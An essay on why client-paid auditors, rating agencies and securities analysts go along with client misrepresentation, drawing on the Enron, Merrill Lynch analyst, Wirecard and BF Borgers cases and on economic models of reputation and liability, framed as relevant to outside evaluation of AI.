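# Why paid auditors and evaluators let clients misrepresent themselves, and what this means for AI evaluation

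## How paid assurance works and what counts as failure

In third-party assurance, someone other than the client or the people relying on it states that the client's claim is true or meets a standard. An accounting firm signs off on a company's accounts, a rating agency grades its bonds, and an inspector passes its factory. Investors, lenders and customers who could not check the claims themselves then act on these assessments. In most of these trades, the client chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement called the client-pays model, or issuer-pays in credit rating. AI developers have begun to bring in outside evaluators on similar terms, and accounting and finance have a much longer record of how such terms work out.

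Paid assurance involves four parties. The client makes a claim, the assessor examines it, the user relies on the result, and a regulator writes the rules and can punish those who break them. Legal scholars call the assessor a gatekeeper. *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby, 2006) records two common senses of the word: an intermediary with a reputation who verifies or certifies things for investors, and a person whose approval a transaction needs before it can close. Both senses fit a single definition, in which a gatekeeper is an outside professional whose approval a client needs or benefits from because others trust it.

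### From hiring to reliance

Federal law requires American public companies to file yearly accounts that an independent accountant has audited, so they have to hire an auditor.

The client's power begins with choosing the auditor. The audit exists for the shareholders, but they are too numerous and scattered to make that choice themselves. *Gatekeeper Failures* (Fox, 2008), a review of a book by the law professor John Coffee, describes how managers became the real principals of most gatekeepers because they hire and fire them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took some power from managers by having auditors report to a committee of independent directors instead of the chief financial officer, but the client still chooses its own auditor.

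The company and the accounting firm then agree on a fee. The firm may also be selling the company tax advice or consulting, and these non-audit services can make the client worth far more to the firm than the audit alone.

Then the auditors ask for ledgers, contracts and interviews with staff. They can write to banks and customers for confirmation, but much of the evidence comes through the client's employees, who know the files better than the auditors do. A client that wants to hide something therefore controls much of what the auditors see.

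Auditors who find a problem can threaten to withhold the support the company needs. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) explains that gatekeepers use this threat privately as they work with a company to correct a false report before it goes out. If the company refuses, the auditors may resign, and in the standard model they do so quietly and keep what they learned confidential. For Cunningham, this confidentiality distinguishes gatekeepers from whistleblowers, who tell the authorities or the public. Auditors are partly both, because a 1995 statute requires them to report illegal acts first within the company and then, if its response is unsatisfactory, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator.

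Some clients have more control over publication than others. A public company has to file its audited accounts, but a private firm that commissions an inspection can often withhold an unwelcome report. It can often also try several assessors, or threaten to switch, to get the most favourable report, which is called opinion shopping.

Finally, a lender or investor relies on the opinion. They can see the signed opinion and the published accounts, but not the working papers or what the assessor and client argued about before the signing. Some months later, the client decides whether to renew the engagement, knowing how accommodating the assessor was. The lender or investor has the strongest interest in a strict assessor but no say in that decision.

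### What each profession vouches for

Auditors attest to claims a company makes about itself, whereas rating agencies and securities analysts, as Cunningham points out, issue their own statements.

| Assessor | What the assessor vouches for | Who usually pays | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The company's financial statements fairly present its position | The company | Investors and lenders |
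| Credit rating agency | The agency's own grade for a debt | The issuer of the debt | Bond buyers |
| Sell-side securities analyst | The analyst's own view of whether a share is worth buying | A bank or broker, partly out of its other business | Investors |
| Inspector | A car, factory or product meets a stated standard | The owner or supplier | Buyers, regulators and the public |

An audit opinion covers less than many readers think. According to Cunningham, the auditing profession has long resisted promising to detect fraud, in large part because a firm that made that promise would risk a lawsuit each time it missed a fraud.

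Unlike an auditor, a sell-side analyst is not paid by the company under study. The analyst works for a bank or broker, and the bank earns money by helping companies issue shares or buy rivals. A company that dislikes a report can take that work elsewhere, which gives it a power over the analyst close to that of a client who sets the fee and decides whether to renew. According to Laby, the main complaint of the early 2000s was that analysts had slowly become adjuncts of their employers' investment banking departments. The analyst also resembles the auditor from the user's side. Fox treats a "buy" recommendation and an audit certificate as the same kind of act, in which a professional pledges a reputation to make a statement more believable.

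Laby objects to treating all gatekeepers alike and sorts them by how independent they are meant to be. Auditors and analysts should act as neutral umpires for an audience they will never meet. Lawyers are dependent gatekeepers, who advance the client's lawful aims, and underwriters (the banks that sell new securities) have features of both. The US Supreme Court distinguished auditors from lawyers in 1984, describing the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes complete fidelity to the public trust. Long acquaintance and mutual trust help a lawyer serve a client but can compromise an auditor's independence, so SEC rules make a lead audit partner leave an engagement after five years and other audit partners after seven.

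An auditor who puts the client's case in its most favourable light, as a lawyer is supposed to, has failed at the job. Laby argues that independent agents make better gatekeepers than dependent ones. But independence in this sense is a norm, and it doesn't change who pays the auditor. Partner rotation, for example, replaces one partner with another from the same firm, which the same client still pays.

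### Why gatekeepers were supposed to be reliable

The case for trusting a paid assessor is economic. In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, Gilson and Kraakman (1984) asked how share prices come to reflect information that is costly to acquire and check. Part of their answer was the reputational intermediary, such as an investment bank. Buyers have little reason to believe an unknown company selling shares for the first time, but they may believe the bank that brings it to market, because the bank will need them to believe it again when it sells another company's shares.

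Fox, following Coffee, explains why a gatekeeper's signature is informative. Over years, the gatekeeper verifies only statements it reasonably believes to be accurate, and users learn to trust it. It builds up reputational capital, which is the future income it can expect because users believe its reports. Because it puts that capital at risk each time it signs, its signature gives users evidence that the statement is accurate.

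Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article *Gatekeepers* added legal liability to this account. Cunningham ranks it, with a 1984 article by Kraakman, as a seminal contribution to the theory. A legislature can make gatekeepers liable for wrongs they could have blocked. This is attractive because gatekeepers stand to gain much less than their clients. An executive may make so much from a fraud that no practicable penalty outweighs the gain. The auditor makes only a fee, so a much smaller penalty should be enough to make the auditor refuse, and the refusal stops the fraud even if the executive is undeterred.

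The conventional view that Laby sets out to criticise can be put as an inequality. Let *F* be the profit from keeping a client by going along with a falsehood, *p* the chance of exposure, and *L* the loss in reputation and damages if exposure comes. A firm that cares only about money goes along when

*F* > *p* × *L*.

If *L* is far larger than *F*, one client's fee, the firm refuses. Users know this, so they can believe what the firm signs.

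Judges took up the argument in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, in which investors in Continental Illinois Bank sued its auditor, Ernst & Whinney, which later became part of Ernst & Young. The bank had run into distress in the 1980s. Taxpayers put in about $2 billion to keep it afloat, and shareholders lost most of the value of their stock. In his opinion for the federal appeals court, Easterbrook (1990) wrote that the fees for two years' audits could not approach what the firm would lose if people thought it would "muffle a client's fraud". Other courts went on to quote this passage, which is preserved in the citation record in Go Syfert's *Khan v. Jenkins* (1990). The opinion also held that accountants must take care over the opinions they give but have no broader duty to "search and sing".

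Later judges used this reasoning to dismiss lawsuits. The Journal of Accountancy (1998) reported that in a case over the clothing company Cygne Designs, Judge Kram ruled that ordinary fees and a profitable relationship did not amount to a motive for fraud. Otherwise, she would have had to assume that the auditor risked its reputation, its licence and huge damages by condoning its client's fraud to keep a fee, which she thought economically irrational. This argument is partly circular, because fear of liability is half of what should keep the auditor honest, and a court makes liability less likely when it dismisses a complaint on the grounds that no sensible auditor would behave that way.

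### The puzzle

Some gatekeepers do seem to have gone along. New York State sued Ernst & Young in December 2010, alleging that the firm had helped the investment bank Lehman Brothers deceive investors for seven years. *Cuomo sues Ernst & Young* (Barr, 2010) reports that the state sought to recover at least $150 million in fees from 2001 to 2008. The complaint is only an allegation, but the sum gives a sense of scale. Ernst & Young had sold its consulting arm, only one part of the firm, for $11 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*. If exposure would have cost the firm a similar amount, going along for $150 million makes sense only when the chance of exposure is below about 1.4 per cent. This calculation is crude, because the price of a consulting business doesn't measure the value of an audit firm's reputation and fees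 are not profit. Still, it shows why the judges in *DiLeo* found the accusation so hard to believe. They compared the fees, *F*, with the loss from exposure, *L*, but left out the probability of exposure, *p*.

Philip Laskawy, who had recently retired as Ernst & Young's global chairman, made the same argument as the judges. He told Knowledge at Wharton that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because the firm's reputation matters too much. Some evidence suggests that reputation does influence firms, at least in their choice of clients. Research described by the Mendoza School of Business found that audit firms with reputation-sensitive clients, such as banks, avoid broker-dealers with high rates of misconduct. Broker-dealers with worse records more often had auditors that served no banks, which suggests that clients turned away by careful auditors may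 still find others.

Someone who accepts the inequality can still explain acquiescence in several ways. Exposure may be unlikely, or less damaging than the judges supposed. The client may be worth more than its audit fee. The partner who signs may not be the one who would bear the loss. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, argues that during the 1990s the expected liability costs of acquiescence fell while its expected benefits rose. All of these explanations revise the costs and benefits but still assume that gatekeepers act rationally, which Laby doubts.

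### Four ways to sign a false report

The cases need sorting before anyone can test those explanations. Fox defines a gatekeeper failure as verifying a statement that the gatekeeper knows, or with reasonable effort could know, to be false or misleading. That definition covers both gatekeepers who knowingly verify false statements and those who are careless, although their incentives are quite different and a remedy for one group may do nothing about the other.

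Acquiescence means approving a client's claim while knowing or suspecting that it is false. New York's complaint about Lehman alleges acquiescence. Proving it requires evidence of what the assessor knew before signing, such as a memo recording the problem, a private opinion that contradicts the published one, or an objection that the assessor dropped after the client threatened to leave.

In other cases, the client deceives the auditor. *Mishkin v. Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co* (S.D.N.Y. 1990), a case in a federal trial court in New York, concerned a man named Herbert, who had hidden about $3.5 million in trading losses at the firm Parr behind sham transactions with unwitting institutional customers. The losses came to light only when he confessed to the SEC, and a trustee with skilled investigators then needed two years to work out how he had hidden them. Forged records and other experienced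 parties who believed the same story suggest deception, but they do not automatically clear the auditor, and the trustee in *Mishkin* still sued. At the drug distributor CBI Holding, managers manipulated inventory figures to raise the chief executive's bonus and mislead lenders, while Ernst & Young gave clean opinions in 1992 and 1993. A bankruptcy court nonetheless ordered the firm in 2000 to pay creditors about $70 million, according to Accountancy Age's *E&Y in court again over fraud failures*, and litigation over that order went on for years.

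An auditor is careless when they miss a misrepresentation that proper work would have caught. An SEC opinion describes how the auditor McNeeley handled a client, AA Capital, that had moved about $1.9 million out of client trust accounts. An administrative law judge found a single instance of "highly unreasonable conduct" because McNeeley knew or should have known that the transfers needed closer scrutiny, and held that McNeeley should lose the right to practise before the Commission for a year. The evidence for carelessness is that the working papers fall short of the professional standard and nothing shows that the auditor recognised the misrepresentation and signed anyway.

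Work that meets the standard can still produce honest errors. Analysts are the clearest example because they make predictions, which Laby observes are frequently wrong. A fall in the share price after a "buy" recommendation doesn't prove that the analyst acted in bad faith. Similarly, the court in *DiLeo* said that only a fraction of companies' financial deteriorations reflect fraud, so investors who allege fraud must point to facts that suggest it. If errors are honest, some should be too kind to the client and others too harsh.

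Real cases are hard to sort this way, as the failure of Superior Bank in Illinois shows. Ernst & Young acknowledged in January 2001 that its auditors had botched the accounting for the value of certain loans, and federal regulators seized the bank that July. The Daily Herald's *Hinsdale bank suing Ernst & Young* reports testimony in which the bank's former chairman spoke of the auditor's "mistake". Accounting Today's *FDIC Sues E&Y Over Bank Collapse* (2002) describes a $548 million suit by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal insurer of bank deposits, which alleged that the firm delayed reporting the misstatement so as not to spoil the sale of its consulting arm. Ernst & Young blamed the collapse on risky loans and falling interest rates, and said it would defend itself. The chairman's and the FDIC's accounts concern the same misstatement, but they differ on when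 somebody at the firm understood that it was wrong and what that person did next. If the allegation was right, the firm also had far more at stake than an audit fee, because the consulting arm's sale was worth $11 billion.

A second assessor can settle part of such a dispute. *AUSA Life Insurance Co. v. Ernst & Young* (S.D.N.Y. 1997) describes how a new president at the contractor JWP found what looked like serious irregularities in accounts that Ernst & Young had certified, and had another large firm, Deloitte & Touche, review both the books and the audits. Such a back-check, a repeat measurement by an independent party, can establish that a report was wrong and that a competent reader could have seen it, but not what the first auditor believed when signing.

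Laby's psychological argument also makes the four categories hard to apply, because an auditor can come to believe a false figure. Laby argues that people in a close relationship with a client judge that client's conduct with an unconscious bias, and that one small misstep can lead gradually to a very large one. An auditor who has talked himself into accepting a doubtful figure does not know or suspect that it is false when he signs, so no email will show that he did. He has not acquiesced in the strict sense, the client may not have lied to him, and his papers may be in order. Such a bias would show only across many reports, as errors that favour the client more often than chance would explain, or in an experiment that changes who pays and keeps the evidence the same.

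## What case reports show: Enron, the analysts and later collapses

To tell whether an assessor knowingly accepted a misrepresentation or was fooled by it, an investigator has to find out what the assessor believed before signing. Investigators found some evidence of this in emails, minutes and working papers after four failures: Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy trader Enron, Wall Street analysts' share recommendations during the internet boom, EY's audits of the German payments company Wirecard, and the audits of a small Colorado firm called BF Borgers.

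### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that its own finance staff ran. A committee of its board later investigated, and its *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes the accounting rule that many of the deals depended on. A company could keep an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets, with that money at risk throughout. In 1997 Enron set up an entity called Chewco to buy out its partner in a joint venture. It found no outside investor for the 3 per cent, financed the purchase almost entirely with debt, and left Chewco off its books anyway. In November 2001 Enron corrected this and a similar error, which cut its reported profit for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, or nearly a fifth.

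In 2000, Enron set up entities called Raptors that supposedly protected it against falls in the value of its investments. In an ordinary hedge, an outsider accepts a payment to bear any loss on the investment. The Raptors would have paid Enron mainly out of Enron's own shares, so Enron still carried the risk. Yet the Raptors accounted for more than 80 per cent of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings for the second half of 2000. Then the shares and the investments fell together, and two of the Raptors could not pay.

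Andersen advised on the structure of nearly all these deals, so it was auditing arrangements it had helped design. Some of its own people objected. Carl Bass belonged to the Professional Standards Group, the internal experts Andersen's auditors consulted on hard questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes emails in which he challenged the partnerships. Enron later wanted to use its healthier Raptors to cover the losses of the two that were failing. Bass and a colleague concluded that Enron would still have to report those losses separately, but the audit team under the lead partner, David Duncan, disregarded their advice, according to trial testimony in Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*. Enron complained about Bass, and the standards group took him off Enron matters. An Andersen executive's handwritten note, quoted in Fox News' *Andersen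 Whistleblower Was Removed*, reads "Client sees need to replace Carl".

The most damaging evidence comes from one week in February 2001. Baird and Picker (2002), in *Enron*, a set of course readings, reprint the board committee's chapter on oversight. On 5 February, Andersen partners met to discuss serious concerns about the LJM partnerships, which Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, also managed. They reportedly decided to suggest that a special committee of directors review whether the deals were fair. On 12 February, two of those partners, Duncan and Thomas Bauer, met Enron's audit committee. The directors apparently held a session without managers so that the auditors could speak freely, but the investigators found no evidence that either man mentioned the concerns. Duncan reported no material weaknesses and said that Andersen's opinion on Enron's internal controls would be unqualified.

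Andersen did warn the directors in general terms, telling the audit committee in May 2000 that dealings with related parties deserved high priority because of their inherent risks. But a client can accept a general warning much more easily than a recommendation to investigate its finance chief.

Enron told its shareholders that it paid Andersen $25 million for the 2000 audit and $27 million for other work. Powers and colleagues found that Andersen had also billed $5.7 million over several years for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals alone. Enron was Andersen's largest single account, according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Arthur Andersen, LLP*, a summary of the later criminal case. But $52 million was only about half a per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. The judges in *DiLeo* had this sort of ratio in mind when they thought it irrational for an auditor to go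 along with a client's misrepresentation.

Outsiders and one insider brought the matter into the open. The short seller James Chanos, who profits when a share price falls, had been betting against Enron since late 2000. He later answered questions for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's inquiry, recorded in *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (2002). Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee who had spent eight years at Andersen, wrote to Enron's chairman in August 2001 to warn that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". He gave her letter to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the deals, and Enron and the firm agreed that its review would not question Andersen's accounting advice. The lawyers saw no need for a wider investigation. Troubh and Winokur thought the scope of the review had largely predetermined its result. In October the *Wall Street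 Journal* reported Enron's losses on dealings with Fastow's partnerships. The directors asked Fastow what he had earned from the partnerships only after press reports. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

By then Andersen had made its position much worse by destroying documents. Its in-house lawyer Nancy Temple noted on 9 October that an SEC investigation was "highly probable", according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents*. She and a partner then repeatedly reminded staff of a company policy of destroying audit papers not needed for the permanent file. Staff destroyed large quantities of paper and electronic records until the SEC served a subpoena in early November. The next day Duncan's secretary sent round an email that included the words "No more shredding", quoted in Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory*.

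A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Perkins Coie's *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen* (2005) explains that the justices faulted the jury instructions and did not judge Andersen's conduct. Andersen is the usual example of how much an auditor can lose, but prosecutors charged it with destroying evidence, not with signing false audit reports. Some large clients had already left before the indictment, and nobody can say how many would have stayed if the firm had kept its documents.

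Andersen explained its failure as an honest error. C. E. Andrews, its head of global auditing, told senators that the firm had made a professional judgement "that turned out to be wrong", according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). He later dismissed the board committee's report as a self-review meant to shift blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). His objection had some merit, since Winokur, a member of the committee, had chaired the board's finance committee when the deals went through, although Winokur took no part in judging the board. But the investigators knew little about Andersen's work partly because Andersen would not let them interview its staff.

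The deals probably belong in different classes. On Chewco, Powers and colleagues could not tell whether the error came from carelessness at Enron or Andersen, or from employees who put their own interests first. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld facts about Chewco's funding, which would make Andersen partly a victim of deception. The LJM partnerships look much more like acquiescence, because Andersen partners discussed serious doubts about them and then gave Enron's directors a clean report.

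The SEC's complaint alleged that Duncan had been "reckless in not knowing" that his audit reports were false (SEC, 2008), a charge that falls between the two classes. According to the magazine CFO, the complaint also said that his own team's fraud-risk questionnaires described Enron's accounting as "highly aggressive". Duncan accepted a permanent suspension from practice before the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether he had known. He may have believed that his reading of the rules on the Raptors was better than Bass's. If so, he did not acquiesce on that point, even if his reading was convenient for Enron.

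### The analysts' emails

The analysts made the doubtful statements themselves. During the internet boom, they recommended shares in companies whose share issues and takeovers their banks handled or hoped to handle. In April 2002, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published an affidavit that compared the ratings of Merrill Lynch's internet research group with its emails. Henry Blodget, who led the group, privately called the internet company InfoSpace a "powder keg" and a "piece of junk" while Merrill was giving it the highest rating. Between the spring of 1999 and the autumn of 2001, the group published no recommendations to reduce or sell a holding.

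According to the affidavit, Blodget's group told management that it had worked on 52 completed or proposed banking deals in a year, worth $115 million to Merrill. His pay rose from $3 million for 1999 to $12 million for 2001. Blodget replied "nothin" when an investor asked by email what was so interesting about GoTo.com except banking fees.

An investor who read only the published reports could not have known about these opinions. Spitzer's office found them because it had the legal power to demand emails. Private complaints had come first. A New York doctor who had lost heavily on InfoSpace brought an arbitration claim, which Merrill settled for $400,000 in 2001.

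Merrill paid $100 million in May 2002 without admitting wrongdoing. In April 2003 regulators announced the Global Research Settlement, under which ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, separate research from banking, and buy independent research for their customers. Blodget paid $4 million and Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, paid $15 million. Both accepted lifetime bans from the securities industry, but none of the ten banks closed because of the affair.

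The InfoSpace emails are about as direct as evidence of acquiescence gets, because the person responsible for the rating wrote down a contrary opinion while it was in force. Merrill protested that Spitzer had taken emails out of context, and some caution is fair, since a contemptuous remark on a bad day isn't a forecast of a share's price in a year. The settlement as a whole is weaker evidence than the emails. The SEC accused three of the ten banks (Merrill, Salomon and Credit Suisse First Boston) of publishing fraudulent research, and made milder allegations against the others. Some of their analysts may have believed what they wrote, since many people with no banking fees to earn were also enthusiastic about internet shares in 1999.

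### EY and Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments and belonged to Germany's main share index. It claimed that partner companies in Asia ran much of its business and that trustees held the proceeds in bank accounts. On 18 June 2020 it announced that EY (formerly Ernst & Young) could not confirm €1.9 billion of this cash, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. Four days later Wirecard said the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within a week of the first announcement. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade.

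Cash is one of the easier things for an auditor to check. The auditor writes to the bank and the bank replies directly, so the client cannot alter the answer. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not get such a confirmation from the Singapore bank where Wirecard supposedly kept large sums, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2020, after the supposed balances had moved to the Philippines, EY contacted the two banks there. They replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their client.

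EY had also received warnings. One of its employees alleged fraud at Wirecard in 2016, and EY's fraud specialists examined Wirecard's purchases in India. The *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015, with help from insiders including a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, and short sellers had also published allegations. Germany's financial regulator responded in February 2019 by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and then filed a criminal complaint against journalists. EY signed the 2018 accounts in April 2019. Wirecard's supervisory board eventually hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the Asian business or the cash.

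EY's fee was small for a firm of its size, and critics have focused on its methods. In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000, and barred EY from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest for two years. EY could keep its existing clients during the ban, although some, such as Commerzbank, left. It also faced large claims from investors. The damage to EY's German practice was serious, but far less severe than Andersen's collapse.

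EY called Wirecard an "elaborate and sophisticated fraud" that even a robust audit might not uncover. The false bank documents and cooperative trustee do point to deception, but the audits were also careless, because EY went so long without asking the Singapore bank itself, a check meant to catch a client's forgeries. Whether anyone at EY also went along with the fraud depends on what the partners made of the warnings. APAS reported a suspicion of criminal conduct to prosecutors in 2020, but its later sanction was for a breach of professional duty, which an auditor can commit without knowing that the accounts are false. An auditor who suspected fraud might avoid asking the bank for fear of the answer, and the working papers would look much the same as if the auditor had trusted the trustee.

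### BF Borgers

SEC (2024) announced charges against BF Borgers, an audit firm that misrepresented its own work. The firm's audits and reviews went into more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In audit reports included in more than 500 filings, it falsely stated that its audits met professional standards. It had 369 clients whose filings relied on its work, and at least 75 per cent of those filings included audits or reviews that fell short of those standards. Staff followed instructions from the owner, Benjamin Borgers, to copy the previous period's working papers, change the dates, and pass them off as current. The papers recorded planning meetings and reviews by a second accountant that had never happened.

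Borgers therefore knew a great deal about the state of the audits but may have known very little about the state of the clients. Global Relay's *SEC charges auditor BF Borgers with ‘massive fraud’* notes that he was the firm's only audit partner, which removes the usual doubt about who in a firm knew what. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and Borgers $2 million, together about $38,000 per client, and both accepted permanent suspensions from practice before the SEC. The firm earned an audit fee from each client and saved the cost of doing the audit. The SEC's own staff investigated, and the scandal did not start with a bankruptcy or a famous client fraud. The best-known client was Donald Trump's media company, which the SEC did not accuse of any wrongdoing.

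None of the four classes fits well. The SEC called the failures deliberate, so carelessness is too mild a word, and it said the firm had also lied to its clients about the quality of its work. But Borgers did not clearly acquiesce either, because he could sell an audit report without forming any view of the client's claim. Many of the accounts may have been accurate, but investors were still harmed because they could not rely on the signature as evidence of that. Some clients may have been content with an undemanding auditor. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) argues that managers often prefer a deferential and perfunctory audit. In a market of such buyers, a firm like Borgers's would have little reason to do the work.

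### Cases chosen because they failed

These cases became famous because something went wrong. There is no scandal to investigate when an auditor privately persuades a client to correct its accounts, or when nobody discovers that an auditor went along with misleading ones. Without counts of both, we cannot tell from these cases how often gatekeepers go along with misrepresentation. Coffee explains Enron by incentives that many auditors shared, but he still calls the company a "maddeningly idiosyncratic" example that cannot by itself prove a systematic failure. He also thinks audit firms or their partners were complicit in only a minority of audit failures.

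Coffee cites an international forum of audit regulators whose members found deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2017, down from 47 per cent in 2014. A deficiency is a fault in the auditor's work, and the accounts may still be right. The figure therefore includes careless audits of honest companies, and it does not show what the auditors believed.

The way cases come to light also distorts the sample. Journalists and short sellers did much to expose Enron and Wirecard, and both groups stood to gain from being right about a large listed company. A small private supplier has no public shares to bet against, and few newspapers would spend years investigating one. Inspection failures at such suppliers could therefore be more common than the famous cases suggest and still go unnoticed. Insiders can expose failures at private companies too, but they need someone who will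 listen. Enron sent Watkins's warning to a law firm that had worked on the deals she questioned.

Hindsight makes the internal evidence look clearer than it was at the time. Large audit firms employ experts to challenge audit teams, so a search of the files after any bankruptcy would probably turn up an overruled objection. Judging how much weight Bass's emails deserve would require comparing them with emails about companies that did not collapse.

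The cases also cannot isolate a cause. At Enron, Andersen was simultaneously earning large consulting fees, auditing deals it had helped design, and dealing with a client that could get a critic reassigned. Any one of these might have been enough to compromise the audit, or none might have been without an unusually compliant lead partner. Separating these causes requires comparing companies that are alike in all but one respect. Even judging whether Andersen was a worse auditor than its rivals requires the accounts of its hundreds of other clients.

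## Why reputation may not stop an auditor: the economic models

Economists can separate the motives that were mixed at Enron by modeling what an assessor gains and loses from approving a false claim and changing one term at a time. Their simplest model gives a reason to trust large audit firms. In much of the later work, economists keep that model's arithmetic but dispute the values that go into it.

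### Other clients as a bond

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. An auditor who finds every breach but reports none therefore provides no quality. A companion paper by DeAngelo explains why an auditor might not report a breach, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the steps of that explanation in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*.

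The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the business. Firms bidding for a new client therefore offer the first year below cost, a practice known as low-balling, and expect to recover the money later. As an invented example, suppose an audit costs $120,000 in the first year and $80,000 in each later year, and an auditor who already knows the client can charge $90,000 without losing it to a rival. A firm that expects to keep the client for five years can bid $80,000 for the first year. It loses $40,000 that year and earns it back at $10,000 a year over the next four. If the client leaves after the second year, the firm does not recover the remaining $30,000. This gives the client leverage over its auditor even if the client buys no other services from the firm.

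DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to resist pressure from any one of them. A firm caught helping one client deceive investors may lose the profit it expects from the rest, so that profit acts as a "collateral bond" against cheating. A firm with more clients has more to lose and should therefore be more independent.

The argument reduces to a short condition. Let a firm have *N* clients, each worth *V* in future profit, and let one of them threaten to leave unless the firm approves a false claim. As before, *p* is the chance of exposure. Let *s* be the share of the firm's clients that would then leave. Approving the claim saves *V* and carries an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *N* × *V*. Since *V* cancels, going along pays when

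*p* × *s* × *N* < 1.

Suppose an auditor that goes along with a client's misrepresentation has a 1 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure would lose it 20 per cent of its clients. A firm with 2,000 clients should refuse, because it expects to lose four clients by going along and would save only one. The break-even point is 500 clients. For a partner whose pay rests on three clients, the expected loss is 0.006 clients, which looks negligible. Exposure might well lose that partner all three clients instead of a fifth of them, but this raises the expected loss to only 0.03 clients.

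When clients differ in size, as real ones do, going along is profitable if the client's share of the firm's total profit is larger than *p* × *s*, which is 0.2 per cent in the example. Enron's payments to Andersen were about half a per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. If revenue is a fair stand-in for profit, Andersen would have gained by going along at the example's values. If it had expected to lose every client if exposed, as eventually happened, *p* × *s* would have been 1 per cent and it should have refused. The result depends on *p* and *s*, and nobody has measured either.

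Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditing has a steep learning curve, and that DeAngelo said little about why a client would want a strict auditor. They also found the link between an audit firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach vague, because a bond gives the firm a reason to report a breach but only indirectly a reason to look for one. Early tests were inconclusive. One study they review followed 51 listed companies that moved between the eight largest audit firms and smaller ones in the 1970s. Share prices tended to rise when a company moved to a large firm and fall when it left one, but the differences were not statistically significant.

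### Damages, and what the condition leaves out

Exposure can also bring lawsuits and fines. If the assessor expects to pay damages of *D* when the falsehood comes out, going along pays when

*p* × (*s* × *N* + *D*/*V*) < 1.

Damages matter most for a small assessor, because it has few other clients to lose. At the same rates of 1 per cent and 20 per cent, a firm with 50 clients would refuse only if it expected damages of at least 90 times the client's value. Many small firms could not pay that much, and a firm has no reason to fear damages beyond what it owns.

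Even a very large judgment adds little to an auditor's expected losses if the chance of exposure is small. Coffee describes a case in which a US court ordered the audit firm PwC in 2018 to pay the FDIC $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. An auditor who saw a 1 per cent chance of such a judgment would expect to lose about $6.3 million, a quarter of what Enron paid Andersen for a single year's audit.

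The law made this term smaller in the 1990s. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that private investors could not sue those who only aid a securities fraud. The 1995 statute that required auditors to report illegal acts also made fraud suits harder to bring. It made defendants who had not knowingly broken the law liable only for their own share of the harm. A knowing accomplice could still owe the full amount, but investors now found it much harder to reach the stage of a suit where they could prove that anyone knew. Fox calls Coffee's case that liability fell "incontrovertible" and attributes much of the fall to the accounting profession's influence in Congress.

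It is harder to say how much this mattered. American penalties and damages after a scandal are often ten times those in Britain, where the rules discourage collective lawsuits. If liability were the main restraint, British auditors should be visibly worse, but Coffee thinks the scandals of 2018 were spread about evenly between the two countries. That is only an impression, and American lawyers may uncover a larger share of the failures because they have more to win.

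The condition also leaves out several things. An auditor can influence *p*, for instance by giving in only on matters of judgement that leave nothing for an investigator to find. The client's threat to leave may be weaker than the model assumes. Fox points out that a new auditor has to learn the company at some expense and that investors wonder why the old one went. Exposure need not drive clients away, since some may be looking for a lenient auditor. The model also treats approval as one deliberate choice by someone who knows the truth, which excludes unconscious bias. Finally, it assumes that users can eventually recognise a bad audit. They cannot do so if auditing is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it.

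### Coffee's explanations

In his 2001 working paper *The Acquiescent Gatekeeper*, Coffee asked why auditors went along with managed earnings, and he added more answers in later work. Fox puts these answers into the same framework. If a firm maximised its own value and always expected to lose more than it gained by approving a false statement, gatekeeper failures would never happen. So every failure means that at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

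Both *p* and *s* are small when an auditor's conduct is hard to observe. Investors never see what the auditor and client argued about, so when accounts turn out to be false, they have trouble telling whether the auditor gave in or was unlucky. As a result, few clients have a reason to leave.

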